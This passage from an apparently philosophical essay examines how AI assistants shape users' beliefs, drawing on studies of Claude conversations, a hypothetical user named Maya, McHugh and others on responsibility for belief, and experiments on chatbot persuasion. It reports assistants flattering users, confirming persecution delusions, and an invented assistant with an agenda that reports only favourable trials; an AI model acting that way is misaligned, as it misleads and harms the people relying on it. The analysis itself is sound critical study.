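The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs.

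Conversations with signs of actual distortion in value judgments or actions got a much smaller share of positive ratings than average. This is partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well.

The clearest regret came from people who had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write. In a summary of about 50 such cases, involving romantic interests, relatives and former partners, users said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In a summary of about 50 other cases, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted stories. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most kept believing and expressed no regret.

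The test of no later regret is a poor check on false beliefs. A person usually has to find out that a belief is false before she can regret it, so the test is most lenient towards influences that mislead her so well that she never does. A message that goes badly is easier to recognise as a mistake than a false belief is, because the recipient's reaction makes it obvious.

The ratings are weaker evidence against approval at the time. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up might have been for something other than the distortion. We also don't know how they would have rated a more honest reply, and people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. Still, if users had noticed these distortions and disliked them, they would probably have given lower ratings.

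Training an assistant on what users like could make the problem worse. Many developers guide training with preference models, which learn to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts they had designed to elicit distorting replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to select among them. This neither raised nor lowered the share of distorting replies by much, though the thumbs data might have led one to fear a large rise.

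In the rated conversations, potential for distortion became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

All the figures for potential need to be read with care, because a potential for distortion is not the same as harm. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how she understands her own health. Even an excellent doctor has this potential to distort, and whether it does any damage depends on how the doctor uses that position.

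The figures for actual distortion, by contrast, are probably too low, because the researchers saw only single conversations and someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant later. The AI raters also made mistakes, although more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. Other companies' assistants may behave differently or attract different users.

### Telling Maya why the assistant agreed

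Reply (d), in which the assistant agrees with Maya because of her hopes, is far less serious than confirming a delusion. Sharma and colleagues rate flattery and uncorrected minor errors as mild potential for reality distortion, and validating a questionable belief as moderate. But reply (d) works the same way as the flattery in their more serious cases.

Maya would probably be pleased with the reply, so it passes the test of approval at the time. It may well pass the test of no later regret too. If the supplement is harmless and she happens to sleep better that month, she will have no reason to regret the reply and may be grateful for it.

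Suppose the assistant adds, truthfully, "I said it works because you seemed to hope so. If you had sounded doubtful, I would have said it doesn't." Maya learns that the answer depended on her mood and would have been the same whatever the trials had found. If the reply was her only reason for believing that the supplement works, she no longer has one. By Winters's thesis, she then can't keep the belief while seeing that nothing connects it with the truth, so reply (d) fails the test of informed endorsement.

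She might then look up the trials and decide that the supplement probably helps a little. Her new belief could be sound, but it would no longer be based on the assistant's agreement.

The test allows an assistant to adapt to its user in some ways. Suppose Maya learned that the assistant wrote reply (a), which reports the mixed evidence, in short sentences because she sounded tired. She would have no reason to doubt what it told her about the trials, since the short sentences only made the findings easier to read.

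### Endorsement can be induced too

Some of the users who thought they were being persecuted asked Claude, "am I crazy?" They were trying to step back from their beliefs, as philosophers recommend, but they were asking the assistant that had encouraged those beliefs. When it reassured them, they took its answer as further proof.

A milder version of this could happen to Maya. She might ask, "Are you just telling me what I want to hear?", and the assistant might reply that she has been unusually careful with the evidence. She would then endorse her belief and feel that she had checked it. But her endorsement wouldn't be informed, because the assistant would have misled her about its influence.

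Requiring the disclosure to be true would rule out this case, but not every case. Suppose that over several months the assistant has persuaded Maya that her feelings about a health claim are a good guide to whether it is true. The assistant then truthfully tells her that it agreed with her about the supplement because of how she felt. This doesn't trouble her, because she now thinks her feelings are evidence. Winters's thesis doesn't help, since it rules out only beliefs that Maya *herself* sees as unconnected with the truth.

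One could apply the test again and ask whether she would endorse the way she came to trust her feelings. This could start Kornblith's regress, since the assistant might have influenced that judgment too. In practice, the questions can often stop at something that didn't come from the assistant, such as her pharmacist's opinion or the standards she had before she started using it.

Maya's earlier standards aren't always the better ones. If the assistant had taught her some statistics, she might now give less weight to a friend's success with the supplement and more to a large trial. Her former self might have found this cold and unconvincing. But an assistant that could never change how users weigh evidence couldn't teach them to weigh it better. If the lesson is sound, Maya should be able to confirm it with a textbook or a teacher. She would have trouble finding independent support for the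 claim that her feelings predict trial results.

Confabulation is harder to deal with. When Maya hears why the assistant agreed with her, she might sincerely say she would have reached the same conclusion anyway. She might be right, but she might also be inventing a better history for her belief, and she can't easily tell which by thinking about it. Asking her to go through the trials again might help, because she would have to find the support she says was there.

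### When disclosure discredits a sound belief

Knowing more about where a belief came from can also lead people to give up beliefs they should keep. Sosa describes someone who was mistreated as a child at noon on a certain date. The event stood out, and years later he still remembers it extremely well. Then he learns that people's apparent memories of such mistreatment are much less reliable than people commonly assume. His memory is an exception, but he has no way to show that it is.

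His memory is as good as before, but he is now in a worse position to endorse it. Sosa thinks that someone considering such a question has to go by the reasons available to him at the time, even when these are less reliable than the process that gave him the belief. So the person in the example may have to stop affirming something he remembers correctly. A milder case is someone who adds up a long column of figures correctly, then recalls how unsure she is of her arithmetic and begins to doubt the total.

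An assistant could do the same to Maya. Suppose it warns her about a dangerous combination involving her heart medicine, then adds that it put the warning first because people tend to believe what they read first. It might also mention that AI assistants sometimes make confident mistakes about medicines. Both statements could be true and still lead her to conclude that she can ignore the warning. She would have learned something about how the reply influenced her, but the combination would be just as dangerous.

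A dishonest assistant could use such disclosures selectively, because every belief has causes and most causes can be made to sound suspicious. It could explain how advertisers and anxious relatives had shaped the beliefs it wanted her to drop, without mentioning how it had shaped the beliefs it wanted her to keep.

For the test of informed endorsement, Maya therefore needs to know the history of her belief, how much that history matters in this case, and what independent evidence there is. If the assistant tells her that it put the warning first, it should also tell her how the two substances interact and where she can confirm this. She can then judge whether the combination is dangerous, instead of only whether to trust the reply.

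People can't always replace support they have lost. The man in Sosa's example may have no witness or record of what happened. If he stops endorsing his memory after learning the general facts about such memories, that doesn't show anything was wrong with how he came by it.

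## Responsiveness to reasons

The man in Sosa's example can no longer vouch for his memory of being mistreated, although the memory is as good as ever. Suppose an old diary showed that he had spent that whole day somewhere else. If this would make him doubt the memory, he has some control over the belief, even if he never chose or reviewed it. Several philosophers think this is the control that matters. They judge a belief by how it would have changed if the person's reasons had been different.

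### Four claims that can't all be true

McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, uses this idea to explain how people can be responsible for beliefs they don't choose. He starts from four claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

1. There are things people ought and ought not to believe, just as there are things they ought and ought not to do.
2. If so, people can be responsible for their beliefs, as they can for their actions.
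3. Being responsible for beliefs requires the same kind of control over them that people have over their actions.
4. People don't have that kind of control over their beliefs.

The first claim is hard to deny. People ought not to believe that their horoscopes predict their future, just as they ought not to take their colleagues' mugs. But it makes no sense to say that someone ought or ought not to have a headache, and McHugh thinks this is because headaches are outside people's control.

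McHugh rejects one solution, which is to say that people are responsible for whatever reflects their character, whether or not they control it. Someone who can't care about other people's suffering because of a brain injury may be a bad person, but isn't responsible for not caring, because they can't help it.

McHugh instead rejects the third claim. If people controlled their beliefs as they control their actions, they could believe that the sky is green in exchange for a reward. But that would mean ignoring the evidence, and he sees no reason why people must be able to ignore a norm to be answerable to it.

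His other argument is that people don't have this kind of control over their intentions either. One example is the government that can't intend to retaliate just because the intention would deter an attack. In another, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone offers you a large reward just for intending today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The effects would be very unpleasant, but brief and harmless. You can't form the intention, because you know you'll have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. Yet people rightly blame someone who intends to betray a friend, even if the betrayal never happens. So people can be responsible for a state of mind that they can't produce for a reward.

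McHugh therefore replaces the third claim with a weaker one, that responsibility for beliefs requires an *appropriate* form of control. This makes the four claims consistent, but he still has to say which form of control is appropriate.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Dogs can be loyal, but they have no moral duty of loyalty, because they can't be guided by one. McHugh concludes that people are answerable to norms because they can respond to the reasons behind them. He takes the details from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for actions. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they hold, as a first approximation, that someone has the relevant control over an action if it issues from "the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action. For beliefs, McHugh suggests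 perception, memory and reasoning as mechanisms.

Reasons-responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to change one's attitude or behaviour accordingly. Someone washing their hands for the hundredth time today may be receptive but not reactive, because they see that they have reason to stop but are unable to.

On McHugh's account, a person is responsible for a belief only if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that is receptive and reactive to reasons bearing on the belief's truth. Maya's belief in the supplement meets this condition only if, in a suitable range of situations where the trials came out differently, she would notice the difference, or at least take an intelligible view of it, and adjust her belief to fit.

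The only situations that count are those in which the same mechanism is at work. Suppose Maya believes in the supplement because she has read several good trials, but someone has secretly fitted her with a device that would restore the belief if she ever began to doubt it. She never does, so the device stays idle. The device means she couldn't have ended up a doubter, but her belief came from reading the trials, so what matters is what that reading would have led her to believe if the trials had been worse. This example adapts a kind that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous in the debate about free action.

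The two parts of responsiveness can fail separately. People with paranoid delusions hold on to them whatever the evidence, often by explaining it away or even treating it as confirmation. McHugh regards this as a failure of receptivity, which he thinks separates delusions from merely irrational beliefs. Reactivity fails when someone has a disavowed belief, which they sincerely reject but still seem to hold, as some people do with their prejudices. They recognise the reasons against the belief, but it doesn't change.

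An assistant can contribute to the first kind of failure, as Claude did when it treated trivial events as proof of persecution. A user might still have considered that a parked car had nothing to do with her, but a reply like that dismisses the possibility.

The condition is lenient, though. McHugh thinks that people can be responsible even for beliefs they form through wishful thinking, as long as in some situations they wouldn't believe what they wished. Suppose Maya believes in the supplement mainly because she hopes it works, but would give up the belief if she heard that every trial had failed. She may well meet the condition. That leniency is reasonable for deciding whether to hold her responsible. But an assistant that encouraged her wishful thinking would make her belief less responsive to the evidence, even if she remained responsible for it.

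Treating responsiveness as a matter of degree makes that kind of damage easier to notice. Levy (2018), in *Believing in Compatibilism*, illustrates these degrees by comparing drivers. A novice may not realise that a wet road is a reason to slow down. An experienced driver does, and can also adjust speed by smaller amounts. A professional is better still at both. Levy calls the professional's sensitivity to reasons broader and more fine-grained, which gives her more control. Maya's sensitivity would be broad if she considered a trial's length and funding as well as its result. It would be fine-grained if one small failed trial lowered her confidence a little and a large one lowered it a lot.

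### Controlling beliefs without intending to

McHugh uses the term "attitudinal control" for the control people exercise when they revise their attitudes directly for reasons, and says that it roughly corresponds to Hieronymi's evaluative control. People usually exercise it by reasoning. For example, if you intend to get some beer and believe you have to go to the shop for it, you can reason your way to an intention to go to the shop.

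You can form an intention without first intending to form it. Otherwise, you would need to reason your way to that earlier intention too, which would require another one before it, and your reasoning could never start. So you must be able to change your mind without carrying out a plan to change it.

Many beliefs form without reasoning, as when you look at a wall and believe it is white. McHugh still counts this belief as under your control if you are disposed to revise it by reasoning, for example if you learned that something was wrong with your eyes.

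Steup goes further and argues that beliefs are as free as actions. His argument relies on compatibilism, the view that actions can be free even if prior causes determine them. Many compatibilists say that a free action is one that responds to reasons in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steup thinks that most beliefs meet this and the other usual compatibilist requirements. He calls it "chauvinism" to hold that responding to practical reasons makes people free but responding to evidence doesn't. He compares believing something without having deliberated about it to brushing one's teeth, which people do intentionally without thinking about it.

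Steup (2017), in *Believing intentionally*, also argues that this control is direct. In his examples, people weigh reasons for and against believing something, decide which attitude to take, and take it because they have decided to. He concludes that whether people control their beliefs depends on whether they control their will, which is a question about free will in general.

Schmitt (2015), in *Freedom and (theoretical) Reason*, notes that Steup defends two versions of his claim. The broader version is that most beliefs are voluntary if any form of compatibilism is true, and the narrower is that they are voluntary if compatibilism based on reasons-responsiveness is true. The philosopher Anthony Booth raises an objection that threatens even the narrower version. He argues that beliefs might be like other attitudes that respond to reasons without being intentional. Fear seems to be one of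 these. It often responds to signs of danger, and fades when someone learns that the snake they saw is plastic, but people aren't usually afraid on purpose.

In *Compatibilism and free belief* (2009), Booth argues that two of Steup's strategies are incompatible. Steup models free belief on free action, but he denies that believing at will requires an intention to believe which can cause the belief. The two conflict because intentions are a large part of what makes actions voluntary.

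McHugh avoids this problem by conceding that beliefs are not voluntary. His weaker claim is enough here, because an assistant can make Maya's beliefs more or less responsive to evidence whether or not they are voluntary.

### Plans for thinking

If intentions don't guide people's beliefs, perhaps something else does. Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, suggests conditional beliefs, which have the form "q if p". He calls them "plans for thinking" because they commit a person to accepting q on learning p, much as an intention commits her to an action.

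In Kearl's example, Tia draws 99 balls from an urn of 100. All 99 are black, and she becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham draws the same 99 balls, but then someone hits him on the head with a hammer, at just the angle and force needed to make him equally confident. Both have seen the same evidence, but only Tia has drawn a conclusion from it, because her confidence comes from her belief that the last ball is black if the first 99 were.

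Kearl thinks people have control at two levels. Their conditional beliefs guide their inferences, and evidence guides their conditional beliefs. None of this has to be conscious. A contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad may instantly make an inference that would take someone else hours of effort, and Kearl doesn't think this makes her any less of an agent.

When Maya takes an assistant's word, she is following a plan of this sort, perhaps "if the assistant says that a medicine works, it probably does". She may have good evidence for the plan, such as answers her pharmacist has confirmed. An assistant can affect her beliefs by telling her something she applies the plan to or by changing the plan itself.

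This helps with the earlier case in which an assistant spends months persuading Maya that her feelings are a good guide to health claims. When her hopes later lead her to conclude that the supplement works, she is following what she takes to be evidence. The problem is her underlying plan of trusting her feelings, which no good evidence supports.

### Booth's objections to McHugh

Booth also has two objections to McHugh. The first is that McHugh's argument requires some people to act intentionally without having control over the intention. Booth thinks this makes no sense, because anyone who acts intentionally acts freely. McHugh replies with the example of a compulsive hand-washer, who can't help forming the intention to wash but carries it out competently. Booth suggests that such people may not really have intentions, but only mistaken beliefs about what they intend. As McHugh says, it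 is unclear why a mistaken belief of that kind would lead anyone to wash their hands.

Even if Booth were right about this, it wouldn't weaken the argument much. Every genuine intention might be under the relevant kind of control, but we could still ask what that control consists in, and the answer might apply to beliefs too.

Booth's other objection concerns permissive cases, in which the evidence makes it equally reasonable to believe a claim or to suspend judgment. McHugh had argued in earlier work that being unable to believe things for money doesn't really restrict people's freedom, because forming beliefs has truth as its built-in aim, and anyone who ignored the truth wouldn't be forming a belief at all. But in permissive cases the aim of truth doesn't settle which to do, so people must either pick arbitrarily or follow some other consideration. Booth takes this to show that people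 can form beliefs without being guided by the aim of truth.

McHugh compares this to building a house. If two ways of laying the bricks would provide equally good shelter, you might choose the prettier one. You are still guided by the aim of shelter, because otherwise you would also consider pretty arrangements that let in the rain. Similarly, if the trials were truly even, Maya could come to believe in the supplement partly because the thought is comforting, while still caring about the truth. She would show this by changing her mind if the next trial failed.

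McHugh now accepts that people's inability to believe things for rewards is a real limit on what they can do, but he doesn't think they should regret it. They would mostly use such a power to acquire beliefs that their evidence doesn't support. Their beliefs would then follow the facts less closely, and they would act less well too. If he is right, giving Maya the power to believe whatever she liked could leave her with less of the control that matters.

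### Creatures that can't investigate

The best-known objection to accounts like McHugh's comes from Peels, who thinks responsibility depends on people's influence over what shapes their beliefs. In *Against Doxastic Compatibilism* (2014), he grants that beliefs respond to reasons, but denies that this is enough to make people responsible for them. He thinks his opponents' examples are persuasive only because the people in them can also influence what they believe.

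To separate the two, Peels imagines creatures who form roughly the same beliefs as humans when they have the same experiences, but who can't gather evidence, decide to think about something or work on their intellectual habits. Their beliefs respond to evidence, but they can't influence which evidence reaches them. Peels thinks it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what they believe.

Levy, by contrast, thinks these beliefs are up to the creatures. The mechanisms that respond to evidence are part of the creatures, so when the mechanisms respond, the creatures do. He suspects that Peels wants people to control their own control systems. But they could do this only by using more systems of the same kind, and if the original ones didn't amount to control, more of them wouldn't either. Levy thinks influence is useful because it can make a person more responsive to reasons, so a perfectly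 responsive creature wouldn't need it.

Peels (2018), in *The Influence View on Responsible Belief*, replies that a robot is also partly made up of its mechanisms, and people of their digestive systems, so being partly made up of something isn't enough to make its workings one's own doing. He accepts that the creatures have some kind of control, but not the kind that responsibility requires.

Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs?*, agree with Peels that the creatures may not be responsible, but explain this differently. They compare the creatures to thermostats, which react to temperature without treating anything as a reason. Rettler (2017), in *In defense of doxastic blame*, similarly distinguishes being sensitive to reasons from appreciating them, and thinks control requires both.

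This reply may change the example more than it answers it. Peels's creatures have the same experiences and beliefs as humans, so they might also have beliefs about what supports what. If they did, they would be less like thermostats and more like very passive people. Kalis and Schaubroeck are more convincing when they discuss real cases. People who blame Holocaust deniers blame them mainly for not accepting the evidence in front of them, rather than for having done too little research.

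The example matters for respect, whoever is right about responsibility. Suppose one of these creatures got all its news from an assistant that fed it false reports. Nobody would blame the creature for believing them, but its beliefs, which used to follow the facts reasonably well, would now depend on what the assistant preferred. That seems to be a loss of epistemic agency, even though the creature never had any influence over its sources. A bedridden patient with only one device to consult is in a similar position. So an assistant can have a duty to keep people's beliefs responsive to evidence even when they aren't conducting an inquiry of their own that it could respect.

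### One user, two assistants

Maya's responsiveness depends on more than Maya. The example that follows is an invented illustration, and none of these philosophers proposes the measure it uses. Let *p* be the claim that the supplement works better than a dummy pill, and let *r* be the difference between two probabilities:

*r* = P(Maya believes *p*, if the evidence favours *p*) − P(Maya believes *p*, if the evidence is against *p*)

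If *r* is 1, she believes *p* exactly when the evidence favours it, and if *r* is 0, she is equally likely to believe *p* whether or not the evidence favours it.

Suppose Maya hasn't read the trials and will believe *p* only if her assistant tells her it is true, in which case she believes it with probability 0.9. An honest assistant asserts *p* with probability 0.95 when the evidence favours it and, by mistake, with probability 0.10 when the evidence is against it. Another assistant has an agenda, perhaps because its developer has a deal with the manufacturer. It also asserts *p* with probability 0.95 when the evidence favours it, but with probability 0.90 when it doesn't. Multiplying each of these figures by 0.9 gives the probability that Maya believes *p* in that case.

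| | Honest assistant | Assistant with an agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *p* when the evidence favours it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Asserts *p* when the evidence is against it | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Maya believes *p* when the evidence favours it | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Maya believes *p* when the evidence is against it | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| *r* | 0.765 | 0.045 |

Maya has the same disposition in both columns. She listens, and she usually believes what she hears, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart by examining only her. She might even meet McHugh's condition in both, since she might well stop trusting either assistant if she learned that it was biased. Yet her belief follows the evidence quite closely with the honest assistant and hardly at all with the other. A test of whether her beliefs respond to reasons therefore has to cover the assistant as well as Maya.

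More trust wouldn't help her. If she believed everything she heard, *r* would rise to 0.85 with the honest assistant but only to 0.05 with the other. The two assistants behave differently only when the evidence is against the supplement. When the evidence favours it, they make the same claim equally often, so she can't tell them apart.

The confidence an assertion deserves also depends on who makes it. If the evidence was equally likely to point either way before she asked, then when the honest assistant asserts *p*, the probability that the evidence favours *p* is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. When the other assistant asserts *p*, the probability is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so she has learned almost nothing.

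The assistant with an agenda can mislead without lying. If researchers have run enough trials of a useless supplement, a few will probably have had favourable results by chance, and the assistant can report only those, as in reply (b). The search for an optimistic forecast worked the same way.

How well the other replies do also depends on what the assistant would have said if the trials had been different. Reply (a), the report of mixed evidence, does well if different trials would have produced a different report. Reply (c), the frightening one, does badly if the assistant would have frightened Maya whatever the trials had found. Reply (d) follows Maya's hopes, so it contributes nothing to *r* unless her hopes happen to follow the evidence. But reply (e), the bare verdict, can do as well as (a). If the assistant's verdicts closely follow the trial results and Maya believes the verdicts,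 her beliefs will follow the results too, even though she never sees them.

She can protect herself by making her own inquiries. Suppose she asks the assistant that has an agenda half the time, and otherwise asks a pharmacist who is always right and whom she always believes. Then *r* rises from 0.045 to (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.045), or about 0.52. This fits Levy's view that influence over one's sources is valuable because it makes one more responsive. It also shows why it matters if the assistant talks her out of visiting the pharmacist, since *r* would then fall back to 0.045.

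The measure treats the evidence as either for or against *p*, so it doesn't show how confident Maya should be when the trials are mixed, or whether her confidence changes in the small steps Levy has in mind. It can also miss harm if we compare the assistant with the wrong alternative. Without any assistant, this Maya would never believe *p*, and *r* would be 0. The assistant with an agenda raises *r* to 0.045, which counts as an improvement, but it also gives her a false belief in most of the cases in which the evidence is against the supplement. It would be fairer to compare that assistant with an honest one, or with the sources she would otherwise have used.

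### The reliable implant

A high *r* isn't enough either. Suppose someone puts an implant in Maya's brain without her knowledge. It monitors the published trials and makes her believe *p* with probability 0.99 when they favour *p* and 0.01 when they don't. Her *r* is now 0.98, which is higher than the honest assistant could make it. But it would be odd to say that this person had respected her control over her beliefs.

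This is why McHugh, following Fischer and Ravizza, requires the mechanism to be the person's own. His example of a mechanism that fails this requirement is a neural implant that takes over someone's behaviour without their knowledge.

Perhaps he doesn't need this extra condition, since one could say that the implant already fails because Maya never recognises any reasons. It changes her belief when the trials change, but nothing she notices or thinks about makes a difference. She is like Ham, except that someone has arranged for the hammer to fall only when the balls are black. But a more sophisticated implant could also make her feel she has weighed the trials and give her accurate thoughts about what they found. She would then seem to recognise reasons and react to them. Something still seems wrong, and if it is, the reason is that the process isn't hers.

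An honest assistant with an *r* of 0.765 can therefore respect Maya's epistemic agency better than an implant with an *r* of 0.98, even though the assistant leaves her with more false beliefs. She knows when the assistant has told her something, trusts it because of its record, and can stop trusting it if the record gets worse. If the assistant quietly repeated a claim across dozens of unrelated conversations until the claim felt familiar, and she came to believe it for that reason, the assistant would lose this advantage and work more like the implant, even if the claim were true.

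It is harder to say what makes a mechanism someone's own. According to one view in the philosophy of action, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the agents of what it produces. This explains why the secret implant isn't Maya's, since she can't take any attitude to something she doesn't know about. But the view may count too many mechanisms as someone's own, because a sophisticated enough implant could also make her feel that its products were her own work.

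### Could an assistant become part of Maya's own thinking?

Suppose Maya has used the same assistant every day for ten years. She consults it as automatically as she does her memory, and when she says "I looked into it", she means that she asked the assistant. Perhaps the assistant is now one of her own mechanisms. If so, one might argue that its influence on her beliefs is part of how she thinks, and no longer an outside influence to worry about.

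Levy's view gives this idea some support. If people are partly made up of the mechanisms through which they respond to reasons, it isn't obvious that all those mechanisms have to be inside their heads. For example, a person who has worn glasses since childhood sees a road sign through them without thinking of them as a source whose reports she accepts.

However, long use can't be enough by itself. If it were, the secret implant would become Maya's own after ten years in place. She would at least have to know about the assistant and what it does to her beliefs, and be able to correct it or stop using it when it goes wrong. She can do this quite easily with glasses, because a scratched lens blurs everything and she can compare what she sees with what other people tell her. A fault in an assistant can be harder to notice, because it may affect only one subject and the answers can be as fluent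 as ever.

She could test it now and then with claims she knows to be false. If she tried three, and its errors were independent, the honest assistant would endorse all three with probability 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one time in a thousand. The assistant with an agenda would do so with probability 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. But the test works only if she picks claims that the agenda covers, because an assistant biased about one manufacturer's supplements could still answer her questions about geography perfectly.

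Another important difference is who controls the mechanism. Maya's memory can fail, but no company can change how it works overnight. Suppose the developer of her assistant releases an overnight update that makes the assistant assert *p* with probability 0.90 instead of 0.10 when the evidence is against *p*. Her *r* then falls from 0.765 to 0.045, even though her own habits have not changed.

If the assistant isn't part of Maya's own thinking, the developer has corrupted a source she had good reason to trust. If it is, the developer has altered one of her own mechanisms without her knowledge, which is much closer to tampering with the implant. So calling the assistant part of her thinking makes secret changes to it more serious, and doesn't excuse what it does to her beliefs.

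In Kearl's terms, a user's trust in the assistant is a plan for thinking, and it belongs to her to the extent that evidence about the assistant guides it, even if the assistant itself does not belong to her. The same is true of methods she learns from the assistant. If it has taught her to ask how many people took part in a trial, and she now asks this when reading a newspaper, she can also use the question to test the assistant's claims.

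## Persuasion that gives reasons and still misleads

Suppose the assistant with an agenda sends Maya reply (b), which reports only the favourable trials. She reads it carefully, gives each trial a sensible weight and concludes that the supplement works. Many people would call this manipulation, meaning influence that works on a person's judgment in a wrongful way. But philosophers often explain manipulation by contrasting it with giving people reasons, and the assistant has given Maya only reasons.

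### What makes influence manipulative

On one common view, manipulators bypass or disable their target's reason. This view fits a hypnotist who plants a belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a version of it.

The philosopher Moti Gorin objected in 2014 that manipulators can also work through reason. In one of his cases, James wants Jacques dead and knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks life would not be worth living without God. So James gives him good arguments that God doesn't exist. The arguments persuade Jacques and, reasoning consistently from what he already believed, he takes his own life. James's plan depended on Jacques's reason instead of bypassing it.

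Perhaps James manipulates Jacques because he hides what he is doing. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, and they were especially interested in its use by websites and apps. Suppose an app has learned that Maya buys things impulsively after bad nights, and shows her an advertisement for the supplement at four in the morning. She sees the advertisement but doesn't know why it appeared then. Their account explains very well what is wrong with this, but it explains open pressure less well. If Maya's sister says, "After everything I've done for you, you won't even try it?", Maya may see exactly what her sister is doing and still feel too guilty to refuse.

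Robert Noggle's account handles the sister better. He thinks manipulators try to get people to make a mistake, such as believing something false, fearing something harmless or feeling guilty about nothing. He calls the result a "faulty mental state" (quoted in Akbulut et al.). In his 1996 version, the test is whether the *influencer* regards the state as faulty. So an assistant that thinks astrology is nonsense manipulates Maya if it tells her that the stars favour the supplement, but a sincere astrologer who tells her the same thing does not.

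James is a harder case for Noggle, since James may think his arguments are sound and that Jacques is right to accept them. Noggle could reply that James is exploiting a different mistake, about what makes life worth living. It is also unclear how Noggle's account applies to an influencer with no view about what is true. For example, an assistant that has learned to say whatever users like need not be trying to get anyone to make a mistake.

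Michael Klenk's 2022 account of manipulation covers that assistant. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they want to influence someone and don't care whether their method reveals reasons to that person. James is careless in this sense, because he would have used a bad argument if it had worked better. But the account may be too broad. Someone who puts on cheerful music to lift a friend's mood probably isn't thinking about whether the music reveals reasons to be cheerful, and few people would call that manipulation.

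### Nudges as reasons

Some influences may only appear to bypass reason. A nudge presents options in a way that makes people more likely to pick one, while leaving the others available. A standard example is an employer who enrols workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Critics say that this exploits laziness, but Neil Levy argued in 2019 that nudges give people reasons. Workers can sensibly take the default as a recommendation from their employer, much as they would take a colleague's advice to join.

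Levy's point applies to many of an assistant's choices about presentation. If the assistant puts the warning about Maya's heart medicine at the top of its reply, she will probably take the position as a sign that the warning is important, which it is.

One reply to Levy is that not every nudge works as a recommendation. Some workers stay in the pension scheme because they never opened the letter, so they aren't responding to a recommendation. But even where Levy is right, a nudge can give people a misleading reason. Suppose a shop puts its most profitable supplement at eye level, and customers take this as a sign that it is the best. They are responding to evidence, but the shop chose the shelf for profit, not quality. Levy's argument weakens the objection that nudges bypass reason, but it doesn't show that the people using them are honest.

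### What makes chatbots persuasive

The largest experiments suggest that the most persuasive chatbots rely on facts, or at least on claims that look like facts, more than on psychological tricks. So the danger of persuasion may not lie mainly in avoiding reasons.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with political statements, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

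Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade, chosen at random. Participants moved 8.3 points towards the model's side when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when it was told to provide facts and evidence. Some popular psychological techniques, including moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only about 0.4 points.

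Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so this figure is less reliable than the comparison between instructions, but the two results are consistent. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

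The evidence is more mixed on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

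Were the more persuasive models less accurate? Often, but not always. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access rate 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive *and* more accurate. The trade-off appeared when someone changed a model's training or instructions:

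- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- When the researchers told the March version to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% under the other instructions.
- The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. Using it with open models added 2.3 points of persuasion and cost 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

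The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that models asked for more and more facts eventually run out of accurate ones and start inventing them, the science writer Patricia Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

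A chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. It would make about 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate. Counting a chatbot's true claims is therefore a poor way to measure how well it informs people, since a chatbot that makes more true claims may also make more false ones.

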